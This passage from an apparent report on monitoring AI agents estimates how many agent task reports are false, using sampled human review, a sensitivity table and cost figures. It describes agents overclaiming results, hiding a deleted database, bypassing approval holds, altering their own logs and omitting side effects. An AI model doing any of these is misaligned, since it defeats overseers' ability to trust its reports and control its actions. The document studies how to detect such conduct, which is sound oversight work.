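Redoing a few randomly chosen tasks each week could still be useful. Ten would cost about $4,000 and might reveal that an agent's program handles only the cases its own tests cover.

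### Changing two assumptions

The table shows how the estimated false rate for all 10,000 reports changes with the reviewers' catch rate and the number of false reports they find among the 300 unflagged ones. The estimates assume that reviewers never mark an accurate report as false.

| False reports found among 300 unflagged | Reviewers catch 100% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 60% | Share missed by reviewing only flagged reports |
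|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 61% |

The overall rate depends heavily on both inputs. The share of all false reports that are in the unflagged group depends only on the number found there, as long as reviewers are equally accurate in both groups. If reviewers caught 80 percent of false reports in the flagged group but only 60 percent in the unflagged group, that share would rise from 34 to 41 percent in the middle row.

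In the bottom row, the software flags fewer than half of the false reports, so the company should improve the detector before hiring more reviewers. It should also move some reviews from the flagged to the unflagged group if it wants a precise estimate. Finding a false report still costs less in the flagged group, since each one found in the unflagged group would cost about $1,170. The unweighted rate of about 15 percent is too high in every row.

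### What the plan cannot detect

The sample will usually miss rare disasters. If one unflagged report a week conceals a deleted database, reviewers have a 300 in 9,400 chance of examining it, or about 3 percent. Holding deletions for approval is a much better defence, provided the agent can't bypass the hold.

Small changes are also hard to detect from week to week. With a weekly standard error of 0.56 points, the false rate would have to change by about 1.6 points before the company could be fairly sure the change was not due to chance. Combining four weeks of reviews halves the standard error, but only if the agents stay the same over those weeks. Clustered errors, such as those from one broken tool, would make weekly comparisons even less reliable.

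Reviewers can find only what the evidence shows. An agent that altered its own log, or opened files without really checking them, might pass every check in the plan. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit and add that their human graders may have missed flaws in long or complicated transcripts. Seeding false reports can measure such misses only for the kinds of false report that the company already knows how to make.

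The estimate also leaves out harmful side effects that an agent didn't mention and poor work that it reported accurately. Reviewers should record these separately from overclaims.
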